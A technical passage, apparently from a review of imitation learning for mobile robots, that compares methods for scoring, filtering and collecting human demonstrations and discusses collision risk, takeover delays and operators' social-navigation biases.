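Here δₜ is the average difference between the actions that the policy and the demonstrator choose at step t, in the states that the policy reaches. In a run of 200 steps, a difference at the first step counts 200 times as much as one at the last step, because the robot has more steps left in which to go off course.

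Belkhale and colleagues call this difference *action divergence*. Inconsistent demonstrators increase it because a policy can't easily match actions that vary between visits to the same state. Their second property, *transition diversity*, is the variety of states that can follow the same action in the same state, for instance because a wheel slips. It exposes the demonstrator to more situations without making the commands less consistent.

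This definition is incomplete for safety because Q does not count the demonstrator's own collisions. An operator who clips the same door frame on every run can still produce a dataset of excellent quality by this definition.

Their simplest experiment is also the closest to navigation. A point had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and a script demonstrated routes to the left and right of the obstacle. The researchers added noise either to the script's commands or only to the motion that resulted from them. They set the noise levels so that both kinds spread the demonstrations over the same range of states.

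With 1,000 demonstrations, noise in the motion tended to improve the policy, and noise in the commands was only moderately worse. With ten demonstrations, noisy commands did much more damage because there were too few examples to average out the noise. Adding some noise to the motion made the policy far less sensitive to noisy commands. So jolts from the floor can improve a small dataset if the operator corrects for them steadily, but unsteady commands from the operator can spoil it.

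Belkhale and colleagues then measured the RoboMimic recordings and trained their own policies on them:

| Task and operators | Success rate | Average steps per demonstration | Action variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, experienced | 36% | 190 | 0.062 |
| Square, adequate | 12% | 250 | 0.099 |
| Square, inexperienced | 2% | 350 | 0.061 |
| Can, experienced | 56% | 140 | 0.066 |
| Can, adequate | 40% | 180 | 0.079 |
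| Can, inexperienced | 22% | 300 | 0.063 |

Action variance was lowest for the inexperienced operators, although it is meant to reveal inconsistency. The researchers noticed that these operators grasped the nut in quite different places, and suspect that action variance misses such differences in strategy because it is measured at single moments. State diversity did not track success either. Only demonstration length ranked all three groups correctly on both tasks.

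### Newer policies and the value of filtering

Policies have since become less sensitive to low-quality demonstrations. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, trained diffusion policies on all six operators' unfiltered recordings and reached 91% success on Can and 87% on Square. Discarding the half with the lowest skill labels raised success to 100% on Can but did not help on Square, the harder task, where success was 85%.

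Filtering mattered much more in a dataset from 15 non-expert users. Keeping only the half with the best labels raised the success rate from 31% to 71% on Can and from 44% to 73% on Square. A modern policy can apparently tolerate some clumsy recordings, but performs poorly when most of them are clumsy.

The effect of filtering also depends on the task. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *CUPID* that about 15% of the six operators' recordings were enough for the easiest task, lifting a cube. Removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse on Square, but filtering helped on a task in which two arms pass a hammer between them. They suggest that poor recordings do the most harm when a task requires precision.

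### Scoring the motion itself

The scores that are easiest to compute use only the recorded path. *Path length* adds up the distances between successive positions, and *mean jerk* averages how quickly the acceleration changes. Sojib and colleagues cite a study by Sakr and colleagues in which both scores correlated with the success of the trained policy, though on fairly simple tasks. In tests by Sojib and colleagues, neither score was consistent. Path length, for example, depends heavily on where the object and the goal are.

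Sojib and colleagues propose *spectral power* instead. A Fourier transform splits the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast oscillations, and the score adds up the power of all of them:

W = Σ_d Σ_k |X_d(k)|²

where d runs over the three directions in space, k over the frequencies, and X_d is the transform of the position in direction d. They rank the demonstrations by W and discard those with the highest values, on the reasoning that shaky, hesitant operation adds power at high frequencies.

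As defined, though, W doesn't isolate shakiness, and it may work largely because beginners are slow. By Parseval's theorem, the sum over all frequencies equals T² times the hand's mean squared distance from the origin of the coordinate system, where T is the number of steps. The sum therefore depends heavily on duration but not on the order in which the hand visits its positions. Inexperienced operators took about 300 steps on Can and experienced ones 140, so at the same mean squared distance, the inexperienced operators' W would be (300/140)², or about 4.6 times as high, even if they moved just as smoothly.

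It did work in the researchers' tests. They discarded half the data in eight combinations of task, dataset and type of observation, and averaged the success rates:

| Selection method | Average success rate | Approximate time to rank one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 58% | None |
| Skill labels | 72% | None, once someone has labeled the runs |
| DemInf, which favors varied states and predictable actions | 71% | 300 minutes |
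| CUPID | 53% | 360 minutes |
| Spectral power | 74% | 10 seconds |

Sojib and colleagues also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a real robot arm to open a microwave. Each participant recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations, which the researchers used to fine-tune a large pretrained policy. Training on all the recordings led to success in 15% of 100 trials. Discarding the 40% of recordings with the most spectral power raised the success rate to 38%. For one participant, DemInf did better, with 35% against 15%.

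The researchers acknowledge that the score does not measure whether a demonstration succeeded, so a smooth demonstration that failed can pass. They accept this because beginners' failed attempts can still show useful recoveries.

### Scoring demonstrations by how the trained robot performs

An operator can complete a task in a way that a robot can't reliably copy. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, give the example of picking up a spoon by its edge, which a careful person can manage but which often fails when the robot tries it. Their method, Demo-SCORE, uses the robot's own attempts to find such demonstrations:

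1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run several saved versions of it and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train a small classifier on the attempts of one version to predict, from the robot's state at each moment, whether the attempt will succeed. Repeat this for the other versions except the last, and use the last version's attempts to choose the best classifier.
4. Apply the classifier to every moment of each demonstration and average the predictions. Discard the demonstration if its average is below the classifier's average for the robot's own attempts.
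5. Train a new policy on the rest.

On a simulated version of the Square task, with a mix of human and scripted demonstrations, average success rose from 79.9% to 94.4%. On four tasks with real arms, it rose by almost 30 percentage points on average, with 30 trials per policy and task. The method discarded demonstrations that approached a strawberry from above or gripped a pen by the edge of its cap. A filter based on outcome would have kept these demonstrations because they had all succeeded.

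However, the classifier scores states without considering what the operator did in them. Suppose the robot often crashes once it is 20 cm from a wall. The classifier then learns that this distance predicts failure, and it gives low scores even to the moments when a good operator is steering the robot away from the wall. If those moments make up enough of the run, Demo-SCORE discards the recovery that the robot needed. Chen and colleagues warn that their method can reduce coverage, and they recommend it for the last stage of training, after the policy has learned from broader data.

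CUPID, the method of Agia and colleagues, connects the outcome to individual demonstrations more directly. It uses *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example had counted slightly more, without retraining the model. For a demonstration ξ, the score is

score(ξ) = average over test runs τ of (R(τ)/T) · Σ I((s′, a′), (s, a))

The sum covers every moment (s′, a′) of the test run and every moment (s, a) of the demonstration. I is the estimated change in the log-probability that the policy takes action a′ in state s′ if training gives a little more weight to (s, a). R is +1 for a successful test run and −1 for a failed one. Making the robot's actions in failed runs more likely therefore lowers a demonstration's score, and engineers can remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores.

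Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on a real robot arm that had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations, the arm slid the bin into place, and in the other third it picked the bin up and moved it first. For the test, the researchers shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and failed every time. Policies trained on data curated with CUPID picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials, with 25 trials per policy.

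DemInf did not fix this problem. It rated the pick-up demonstrations as poor because their motions varied more, even though these demonstrations showed the strategy that still worked. In the RoboMimic tests, DemInf kept the demonstrations that people had labeled as most skilled, yet policies trained on CUPID's selection did as well or better. Agia and colleagues report that selecting demonstrations by intuitive quality scores sometimes does worse than choosing them at random.

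This contradicts the table from Sojib and colleagues, where policies trained on the data CUPID selected did worse than policies trained on all the data. Each group set up its rival's method itself and found its own method to be the best. Sojib and colleagues also always discarded half the data, whereas Agia and colleagues tried many amounts. Without an independent comparison, neither ranking is very reliable.

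Demo-SCORE and CUPID both require test runs in which the robot fails. This is acceptable if it drops a strawberry, but Sojib and colleagues warn that running a policy trained on mixed-quality data can be risky. Serious failures may also be too rare to use. If a policy collides in 1% of its runs, 100 test runs contain one collision on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. CUPID can still be useful for explaining an accident afterwards. It is the subject of a chapter in Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which combines it with monitors that try to detect a failure while the robot is running.

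### Keeping poor recordings but limiting their effect

In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) argue that discarding poor recordings is wasteful because a clumsy operator may still have chosen a good route. The usual alternative is to train on all the recordings and give the poor ones less weight, but the policy still learns some of their faults. Their method uses the poor recordings for only part of what a diffusion policy learns.

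To train such a policy, engineers add random noise at many different levels to a recorded sequence of actions, and the network learns to recover the original. At high noise levels only the broad shape of the movement survives, so the network learns the overall plan, while at low levels it learns fine detail. In a maze example, the policy first picks a route, then adjusts it to clear the walls, and finally smooths it.

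Enough noise makes good and poor recordings nearly indistinguishable. If p and q are the distributions of good and poor action sequences, and p_σ and q_σ are the same distributions after adding noise of standard deviation σ, then

TV(p_σ, q_σ) ≤ TV(p, q) · D/(2σ)

where TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones, and D is the largest distance between any two sequences. With σ = 5D, at most a tenth of the original difference remains. The policy can then train on the poor recordings with little risk of learning their faults.

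The method therefore uses good recordings at every noise level and poor ones only at levels above an upper limit or below a lower one. Poor data can help at low noise when the small movements are sound but the plan is wrong, as when an operator grasps well but picks up the wrong object. Wei and colleagues show how to estimate both limits from the data.

They tested the method with 2.4 million robot recordings of very uneven quality. On two real tasks it beat the usual weighted training by up to 33%, and it kept improving as they added more low-quality data, while weighted training leveled off. They contrast their findings with those of Dexora, a project that improved its policy by discarding the least smooth 80% of its demonstrations. In their tests, adding demonstrations that were not smooth improved the policy, and the robot's movements stayed smooth.

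On a delivery robot, the method should suit an operator who chooses sensible routes but steers unsteadily. It would be a poor match for one who drives smoothly between two people in conversation, because that operator's mistake is the choice of route. Someone also has to choose the trusted recordings beforehand.

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, separate the good and bad parts of a single run. Operators often make a mistake and then correct it. A robot that copies the whole run learns the mistake too, but discarding the run loses the correction. With the researchers' method, a person only has to mark where each correction starts.

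A network then learns to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. Away from the marks, it learns that progress rises steadily over a successful run. Around each mark, it learns that the situation was better shortly before and becomes better again shortly after. The loss for each such comparison is

−w · log σ((V₊ − V₋)/c)

where V₊ and V₋ are the estimates for the better and worse moments, σ(·) is the logistic function, c sets how sharply the loss reacts, and w is smaller for moments further from the mark. The estimates therefore drop as the operator goes wrong and rise again during the correction.

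The policy trains by behavior cloning on short pieces of each run, each weighted from 0 to 1 according to its gain in progress. An average gain gets a weight of 0.5, a gain two standard deviations below average gets 0, and a gain two standard deviations above average gets 1. The policy therefore learns to copy the recovery from a mistake, mostly without copying the mistake itself.

Qin and colleagues marked corrections in 30 runs per task, trained a network on them, and used it to weight up to 200 other runs. Plain behavior cloning succeeded in 41% of 80 trials across four tasks with a real arm. Weights based on steady progress alone raised the success rate to 63%, and weights that accounted for corrections raised it to 80%. The largest gains were on stacking blocks (from 45% to 95%) and opening a drawer (from 10% to 60%).

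This method relies on marking the operator's corrections, so it seems ideal for cases where an operator drifts toward a wall and steers back. It misses errors that the operator doesn't correct. For example, if an operator passes a few centimeters behind someone's heels without noticing, the recording looks like steady progress.

### A smoothness filter and five near misses

Suppose a company has 100 recordings of a robot driving down a corridor. In five of them, the robot drifts toward a person or a wall, and the operator brakes hard and steers away. The hard braking makes these runs rough, so an engineer who drops the ten roughest runs removes all five.

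The remaining 90 runs look better by most measures. They are smoother and more consistent, and the validation loss will probably fall. But the filter removed every recorded recovery. If each lasted two seconds, the recoveries made up only 100 of the 20,000 recorded moments. Deleting ten runs at random would have removed half a recovery on average, with about a 1 in 300,000 chance of removing all five.

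Here is what might happen when the company trains a policy on each set. The numbers are invented, but they show how a filter can raise the success rate and the collision rate together:

| | All 100 runs | 90 smoothest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stalls or gets lost | 10% | 4% |
| Robot drifts into a near miss | 5% | 3% |
| Share of near misses that end in a collision | 20% | 80% |
| Collision rate | 1% | 2.4% |
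| Success rate | 89% | 93.6% |

The filtered policy drives better and gets into dangerous situations less often, but it has never learned to recover from them, so it collides more than twice as often as the unfiltered policy. The company would be unlikely to notice this difference with 20 or 30 trials per policy, as in the experiments with real robot arms. Distinguishing a collision rate of 1% from one of 2.4% takes about 1,300 trials per policy by the usual statistical standards.

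The results could also be reversed if the five operators caused their near misses by driving carelessly, because a policy that copies the whole runs would learn the careless approach along with the recovery. Keeping only the part of each run after the operator starts to correct would avoid that. The engineer could also watch the ten runs before deleting them, which would take less than four minutes.

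Filtering demonstrations by the robot's own performance doesn't automatically solve this problem. If the robot collides in 1% of runs, 100 test runs give CUPID about one collision as evidence that the recoveries matter. If CUPID counts ten stalls and one collision as eleven equal failures, it will mostly favor demonstrations that prevent stalling.

### The same methods in a corridor with a pedestrian

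Some of these findings should carry over to navigation because they concern the training rather than the task. Behavior cloning uses the same loss for a wheeled robot as for a robot arm, so noisy commands should also do the most damage in small datasets, and a robot trained without examples of recovery should also be unable to recover from mistakes. In simulated tasks, simple filters that deleted the moments that looked unsafe worked worse than DexDICE, which weights all the demonstrations, and this fits the expectation that recoveries are needed.

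What counts as a good demonstration is less likely to carry over. A can doesn't step aside for a robot arm, but a pedestrian may step aside for a badly driven robot. Take the two corridor runs from the discussion of selection criteria: the 20-second run that forces a pedestrian against the wall, and the 24-second run in which the operator pulls over and waits. None of the papers includes such a test, but the way each method works suggests what it would do:

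| Method | Run it would probably favor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | Forcing the pedestrian aside | The straight path is shorter |
| Mean jerk | Forcing the pedestrian aside | The robot never brakes for her |
| Spectral power | Forcing the pedestrian aside | Waiting raises the score by about 44% at the same average distance from the origin |
| Demo-SCORE and CUPID | Neither | Both ways of driving succeed as long as people give way |
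| Weights based on corrections | Forcing the pedestrian aside | Waiting brings little visible progress, and neither run contains a correction |
| Ambient Diffusion Policy | Whichever the engineer trusts | The method starts from a set of recordings that someone has chosen |

Even the RoboMimic skill groups might be misleading for navigation. The experienced operators' demonstrations were much shorter than the beginners', which is a fair sign of skill with a robot arm. But in a crowded corridor, an operator may have the shortest runs because they never wait for people to pass.

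CUPID would be the easiest of these methods to adapt, because engineers can choose what counts as a failure. They could set R to −1 whenever the robot comes within half a meter of someone or makes a person change course. Demonstrations that encourage the robot to push through would then score lower, but only if the test runs include people who behave like pedestrians and someone records when they had to move.

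## Experiments that change how demonstrations are collected

Filtering and weighting can only use situations that someone has recorded, and recordings of flawless driving do not show how to recover from mistakes. Researchers have therefore changed how they record demonstrations by shifting the camera image, disturbing the steering, or letting a partly trained robot drive until a person takes over. Most of these methods require the demonstrator to do something other than drive well, and some put bystanders at more risk during data collection.

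### Shifted camera views in ALVINN

ALVINN was a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University using camera images. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1991) trained it in about five minutes while a person drove the van at 4 miles (6 km) per hour. He expected two problems. The network would never see how to get back to the middle of the road, because the person would stay there. A long straight stretch near the end of training could make the network forget how to take curves.

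He solved the first problem by having software make 14 extra images from each original. Seven showed the road as if the van were further to the left and seven as if it were further to the right, in steps of 25 cm. The driver's command was only correct for the van's real position, so each new image also needed a new command. Pomerleau calculated the command that would steer the van to the point the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead. For example, if the image places the van 1 m too far right on a straight road and the point is 10 m ahead, the van has to follow a left-hand arc with a radius of about 50 m. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains this calculation and describes a version in which he also rotated the images by up to six degrees.

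The extra images also helped with the second problem by adding variety on straight roads. The network trained on a store of 200 images, and each new set of 15 replaced ten that it already handled well and five chosen at random. Without the random replacements, images where the driver had given a wrong command would have piled up in the store, because the network could never learn to match those commands.

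Different ALVINN networks drove for up to half a mile on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a highway, at up to 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau gives no collision rate and does not compare these networks with ones trained without the shifted images, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

This method requires nothing new of the driver and adds no risk, because the van never leaves its line. But it works only if geometry alone determines the right correction. If a shifted image places the van 1 m closer to a pedestrian, a real driver might brake, while the formula only changes the steering angle. NVIDIA's side cameras have the same limitation. Shifted images also can't show anything the driver never passed. One ALVINN network learned to use a ditch on the right of a dirt road as a guide for steering, and the van swerved from side to side when it came back with the ditch on its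 left.

### Noise in the driver's commands

The noise that LiCS adds to a simulated robot's commands makes the demonstrator produce real corrections. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, had earlier worked out how strong such noise should be. They reasoned that it should resemble the mistakes that the trained robot will make:

1. The demonstrator records some runs without noise, and the researchers train a first policy on them.
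2. They compare the policy's commands with the demonstrator's commands in the same states.
3. The demonstrator records more runs while a computer adds noise of about that size to every command. The dataset keeps the command that the demonstrator gave, without the noise.
4. The researchers train the policy on all the runs, and can repeat the procedure.

For a single command, such as the turn rate, the variance of the noise is

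σ² = c · average of (π(s) − a)²

where π(s) is the policy's command, a is the demonstrator's, and c allows for the larger errors that the policy will make when it drives alone. If the two typically differ by 0.1 rad/s and c is 3, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.17 rad/s.

Laskey and colleagues first tested DART on four simulated walking and running figures, with a program as the expert. DART performed as well as DAgger, in which the expert labels states that the robot reaches by itself. On the most complex figure, DART's noise lowered the expert's score during data collection by only 5%, while DAgger's half-trained policies scored more than 80% below the expert. DART would therefore probably be much safer during data collection on a real robot.

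Four people with robotics experience then taught a real robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Each recorded ten runs without noise, then 30 more under each of three conditions: no noise, c = 3, and c = 6. The resulting policies succeeded in 49%, 79%, and 72% of tests, respectively. The researchers suggest that the strongest noise may have been too much for the demonstrators. But if each condition had 80 tests, 20 for each person, a difference of 7 points or more between the two noise levels would occur by chance about a third of the time.

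Laskey and colleagues' analysis assumes that noise does not change how the demonstrator drives, which they acknowledge may not hold for people. An operator who drives smoothly on a quiet path may overcorrect when the robot suddenly veers, and the policy then learns the overcorrection. The experiments included no navigation task and did not measure collisions.

### Pushing the robot toward danger

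*SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) pushes the robot in the most dangerous direction during demonstrations, so that the demonstrator has to make, and thereby record, the corrections that prevent collisions. Random noise often pushes the robot away from obstacles or disturbs it where there is nothing to hit.

To find that direction, they calculate a safety value V for every state. V is the smallest clearance the robot will ever have if it steers as well as possible while the disturbance does its worst. If V is below zero, the robot can no longer be sure of avoiding a collision. For a robot that moves at a constant speed and controls only its turn rate, the worst disturbance is

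d = −d̄ · sign(∂V/∂θ)

where θ is the robot's heading and d̄ is the size of the push. If turning left would reduce the safety value, the disturbance turns the robot left. At every step the computer picks a random d̄ between zero and a chosen maximum and adds d to the demonstrator's command. The dataset again keeps only what the demonstrator intended.

The first test used a simulated wheeled robot that drove at 1 m/s among fixed obstacles, with a planning program as the expert. Ciftci and colleagues trained ten policies for each setting and started each from 100 random positions:

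| Largest push, as a share of the maximum turn rate | Collision rate | Average cost of collision-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 2,975 |
| 40% | 11% | 3,089 |
| 60% | 7% | 3,156 |

The cost combines distance from the goal, steering effort and other factors, so the safest policy drove about 6% less efficiently than the least safe one. In the same environment, random noise did not make the robot safer, even when DART set its strength. Ciftci and colleagues report a similar pattern for a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway, but omit the figures. Noise that helps a robot reach a bottle may therefore do little to prevent accidents, though both tests took place in simulation with artificial experts.

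In the hardware test, a person used a game controller to fly a small drone between cylindrical obstacles. Both policies learned from very few of these flights, and each then flew five times in each of four test layouts. The behavior-cloned policy collided in 11 of its 20 flights and the SAFE-GIL policy in none. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a policy with a true collision rate of 14% could still complete 20 flights without a collision. Ciftci and colleagues don't report how often the drone hit something while the person was recording demonstrations.

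They also added a safety filter to the behavior-cloned policy, which takes control just before a collision becomes unavoidable. The filter prevented every collision in the simplest layout, but in a harder one the drone still hit an obstacle in 40% of flights, because the filter relied on a model in which the drone responds instantly. Even when the filter worked, the policy had not learned how to continue afterwards, so the drone swung from one side of the course to the other.

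The demonstrator in SAFE-GIL has to recover from situations that a careful driver would avoid. Ciftci and colleagues warn that a strong enough push can leave the expert unable to recover, and they found pushes of 20–30% of the control range to be the best compromise. The demonstrator in the simulation was a program that had no reaction time and couldn't be startled, so the 7% collision rate is weak evidence of what a person could teach the robot under the strongest pushes. The method also requires knowing where the obstacles are and how the robot moves, and applying it to a real pedestrian would mean deliberately steering a robot at someone.

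### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

A robot can also drive itself and ask for a demonstration when it reaches an unfamiliar state. Chernova (2009), in *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration*, combined such requests with corrections that the teacher could make at any time. She tested her methods with up to seven robots at once and noted that a teacher can't give all of them full attention, a problem that the supervisor of a delivery fleet would also have.

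Kim and Pineau (2013), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Imitation Learning*, use a statistical distance to decide when the robot should ask. For the current state s and a dataset D with n recorded states, the distance is

MMD(s, D) = √[ k(s, s) − (2/n) Σ k(s, s′) + (1/n²) ΣΣ k(s′, s″) ]

where s′ and s″ run over the states in D and k measures how similar two states are, with 1 for identical ones. The distance is small if the current state resembles much of the data. If it exceeds a threshold α for every dataset, the robot asks for the expert's command. The robot executes and records this command only if it differs from its own by more than a second threshold, γ.

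Each round of driving produces its own dataset and policy, and the robot uses the policy whose data best match the current state. Separating the datasets keeps rare corrections from being outweighed by other recordings. If the current state matches one correction, that match noticeably reduces the state's distance to a dataset of 20 corrections, but it would barely reduce the distance to a dataset of 1,000 otherwise different recordings.

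In a simulation of a car's pedals, the robot came close to the expert's performance after about 200 answers from the expert, while DAgger needed at least 800. The test on a real robot used a wheelchair with a depth camera on a laboratory track 3 m wide and 15 m long. The wheelchair shared the track with one pedestrian and one fixed obstacle, although Kim and Pineau write of driving through a crowd. They also set α to zero to protect the pedestrian, so a human operator monitored the wheelchair at every moment. The pedal simulation was therefore the only test of the idea that the robot should ask only in unfamiliar states.

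The experiment measured the share of time the operator had to intervene, with four runs per policy. With three fixed obstacles and no pedestrian, the wheelchair drove without intervention after the third round, compared with the seventh for DAgger. In the pedestrian test, the wheelchair learned to steer around the person much as the operator had done, while the DAgger policy came too close to them. When the pedestrian moved first, they often stepped aside, so the robot did not do all the avoiding.

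DAgger did worse partly because its demonstrations were poor. During its training runs, the wheelchair didn't execute the operator's commands, so the operator couldn't see their effect and found it hard to judge how far to turn. The resulting policy made the wheelchair wiggle along the track. The quality of a person's demonstrations can therefore depend on how they are recorded.

Asking for help is useful only if the robot can tell when it needs help. It may ask for help at a harmless but unfamiliar carpet and fail to ask at a glass door, because the door can look just like an open corridor in a laser scan.

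### Letting the supervisor decide when to take over

In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a human supervisor decides when to take control from the policy. When the supervisor considers the situation unsafe, they take over, steer back to safety and return control. The method adds only the supervisor's commands during these takeovers to the dataset.

Kelly and colleagues wanted to avoid a problem with versions of DAgger that share control. In the version they used for comparison, a computer chose at random, moment by moment, whether to execute the person's command or the policy's. The person's share fell from 85% in the first round to 44% in the fifth. Drivers can perceive this switching as a steering delay and overcorrect. In simulation, DAgger's driving became unstable in the later rounds, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag had made the person's commands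 worse. *Deep AutoRally*, a project on high-speed driving, reports that DAgger improved performance when the expert was a program, but recommends ordinary recordings for complex tasks with a human expert.

Kelly and colleagues had a car weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. All methods started with 10,000 recorded moments of human driving and then collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain behavior cloning. The researchers then repeated the training with a real car, but simulated the road and the parked cars. A safety driver sat in the car, while a second person could watch the simulated scene and steer with an extra wheel.

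| Method | Collisions with simulated cars | Times the car left the simulated road |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The behavior cloning and DAgger policies each drove about a kilometer. HG-DAgger had no collisions, but if it drove about as far, its true rate could still be as high as three per kilometer, so the test can't show that it was safer than the others. Kelly and colleagues say the data are too limited for firm conclusions.

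They also used the takeovers to estimate when the finished policy would be unreliable. The policy consists of several networks, and its "doubt" is higher the more their commands differ. The researchers recorded the doubt at each takeover and set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the policy had 12 times as many collisions per meter when it started with doubt above the threshold as when it started with doubt below it.

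The procedure depends on a supervisor who can watch the robot drive for long periods and act at the right moment. Kelly and colleagues say their method is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognize and react to danger. Skilled drivers don't necessarily have this ability, because supervising requires them to predict what the robot will do next, which they don't need to do when they drive it themselves.

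### How a one-second delay gets into the data

Suppose a delivery robot drives at 1.5 m/s toward a stationary person. When the robot is 3 m away, the supervisor can see that it isn't slowing down. If the supervisor needs one second to react, the robot covers 1.5 m before the takeover. Braking at 1 m/s² takes about another 1.1 m (1.5²/2), so the robot stops roughly 40 cm from the person.

A naive recorder stores the whole run. At ten samples per second, that includes ten samples in which a person stands between 3 m and 1.65 m ahead and the command is to continue at full speed. A policy that copies the run perfectly will keep its speed until the person is 1.5 m away and then brake as late as the supervisor did.

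HG-DAgger leaves out the ten bad moments because it records only after the supervisor has taken control. But the new data contain no example of what to do between 3 m and 1.5 m. If the original demonstrations don't cover this range either, the robot may again reach 1.5 m at full speed, and the only response it has learned there is the supervisor's late braking.

Engineers could instead relabel the last second before each takeover with a braking command. Braking from 3 m away would stop the robot about 1.9 m from the person. They could also label that second as bad driving, so that the robot learns from it without copying it, as other methods do with recorded collisions. But because reaction times vary, a fixed one-second rule would leave ten bad samples in the data when a supervisor takes two seconds to react, and would change ten good ones when a supervisor takes over early out of caution.

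The delay also matters in newer projects. In Han and colleagues' campus recordings, a demonstration with a late takeover would include the conventional controller's approach to a pedestrian unless someone edited it out. For Qin and colleagues' method, a takeover could automatically mark the start of a correction, but the mark would be about a second late.

A late takeover can also make HG-DAgger's doubt threshold too high. The robot logs its doubt when the supervisor takes over, and by then it may be much closer to the obstacle and its doubt may have risen. Kelly and colleagues found that even a fairly small increase in the threshold made their system classify dangerous places as safe.

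Bootsma's master's thesis, *Learning Interactively to Resolve Ambiguity in Sensor Policy Fusion for Robot Navigation*, gives the supervisor more time to react. The robot starts with separate policies for its camera and its laser scanner. The scanner may detect only the legs of a table, with enough room to drive between them, while the camera shows that the tabletop is too low to drive under. If both policies react to something but disagree, the robot asks for help and slows down. At 0.75 m/s, the robot in the delay example would need about 1.0 m to stop, including the supervisor's reaction time, compared with 2.6 m at full speed. The robot slows down only if the policies disagree, so this method would not help when both fail to detect the person.

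### Risk during recording and safety afterwards

| Method | What the demonstrator has to do | Extra risk during recording | Navigation tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN's shifted views | Drive normally | None | Real van on roads and paths |
| DART | Correct random disturbances | Small swerves | None by Laskey and colleagues; Ciftci and colleagues tested it in simulation |
| SAFE-GIL | Recover from pushes toward obstacles | Deliberate close approaches | Wheeled robot and aircraft in simulation only; real drone |
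| MMD-IL | Give the right command when the robot asks | A half-trained policy drives | Real wheelchair with one pedestrian; selective requests in simulation only |
| HG-DAgger | Notice danger and take over in time | A half-trained policy drives | Simulated car; real car among simulated obstacles |

Whether the extra risk is worth taking depends partly on how far the finished robot will drive. Suppose a takeover method causes two more collisions during recording than ordinary teleoperation, but lowers the robot's later collision rate from one in 500 km to one in 1,000 km. A fleet that drives 10,000 km a year would avoid ten collisions annually, while a single robot that drives 200 km a year would need ten years to make up for the two extra collisions. These numbers are invented because most published experiments don't count collisions or near misses during recording.

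A total also doesn't show who takes the risk. People on the campus where a company trains its robot could be hit by the half-trained policy, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. The car experiment by Kelly and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because the policy could hit only simulated obstacles, and the researchers stopped testing when pedestrians or other vehicles entered the area. A company could train a delivery robot this way, in an empty yard with simulated pedestrians. The supervisor could then practice late takeovers without hurting anyone, but the robot would learn only from pedestrians who behave as the programmers expected.

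Companies could also test demonstrators on the task they will do. For DART or SAFE-GIL, they could measure how quickly and smoothly an operator returns to the path after a disturbance. For HG-DAgger, they could stage dangerous approaches in a simulator and time each takeover. They would need to check the slowest takeovers as well as the median, because a single four-second lapse at 1.5 m/s lets the robot travel 6 m before anyone stops it.

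## Studies of the habits and biases that demonstrators pass on

A supervisor who always waits until the robot is a meter away from someone before taking over adds a *bias* to the training data, a tendency that repeats in the same direction. As recordings accumulate, the policy learns this bias more exactly, while noise, such as a single late takeover because a phone rang, averages out.

### Four operators and ten thousand passes

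Suppose a company wants its robot to pass pedestrians at the distance that is normal in a certain city. Operators' personal habits differ with a standard deviation of 20 cm, and each operator's distance varies by another 30 cm from one pass to the next. If m operators record k passes each, the typical error of their average, in meters, is

√(0.2²/m + 0.3²/(mk))

The first term comes from the operators' habits and the second from noise.

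| Operators | Passes per operator | Total passes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 10.4 cm |
| 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 10.0 cm |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 5.4 cm |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.6 cm |

With 10,000 passes, a policy could match the four operators' average to within about 3 mm, but that average would still typically be 10 cm away from the city's. Although these numbers are invented, with any similar figures the company gains more from recruiting new operators than from recording the same ones for longer.

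Recruiting demonstrators locally doesn't remove a habit the whole city shares. If people there pass 30 cm closer than people where the robot will work, every row of the table has an extra 30 cm of error.

### Which side to keep and how close to pass

A bias can be harmless, such as a tendency to keep right. In *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning*, Johnson and Kuipers describe a robot wheelchair that watches pedestrians, treats any biases it detects as social norms, and plans its path to follow them. This works well for choosing a side of a corridor, but if pedestrians in a building tended to keep away from homeless people, the robot would treat that as a norm too.

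Xiao, Mead and Mirsky, in *Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation*, compared how people in the United States and Israel avoid collisions. They describe the US as "contact-averse" and Israel as "contact-tolerant", meaning that a light touch between strangers is not uncommon there. They expect a robot from the US to have trouble getting through an Israeli crowd, where people would come closer than it anticipates, and an Israeli robot to seem too aggressive in the US. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of people and robots in transit spaces, likewise notes that no single distance is right everywhere, because the distance people prefer can vary with the situation, their culture and their personality.

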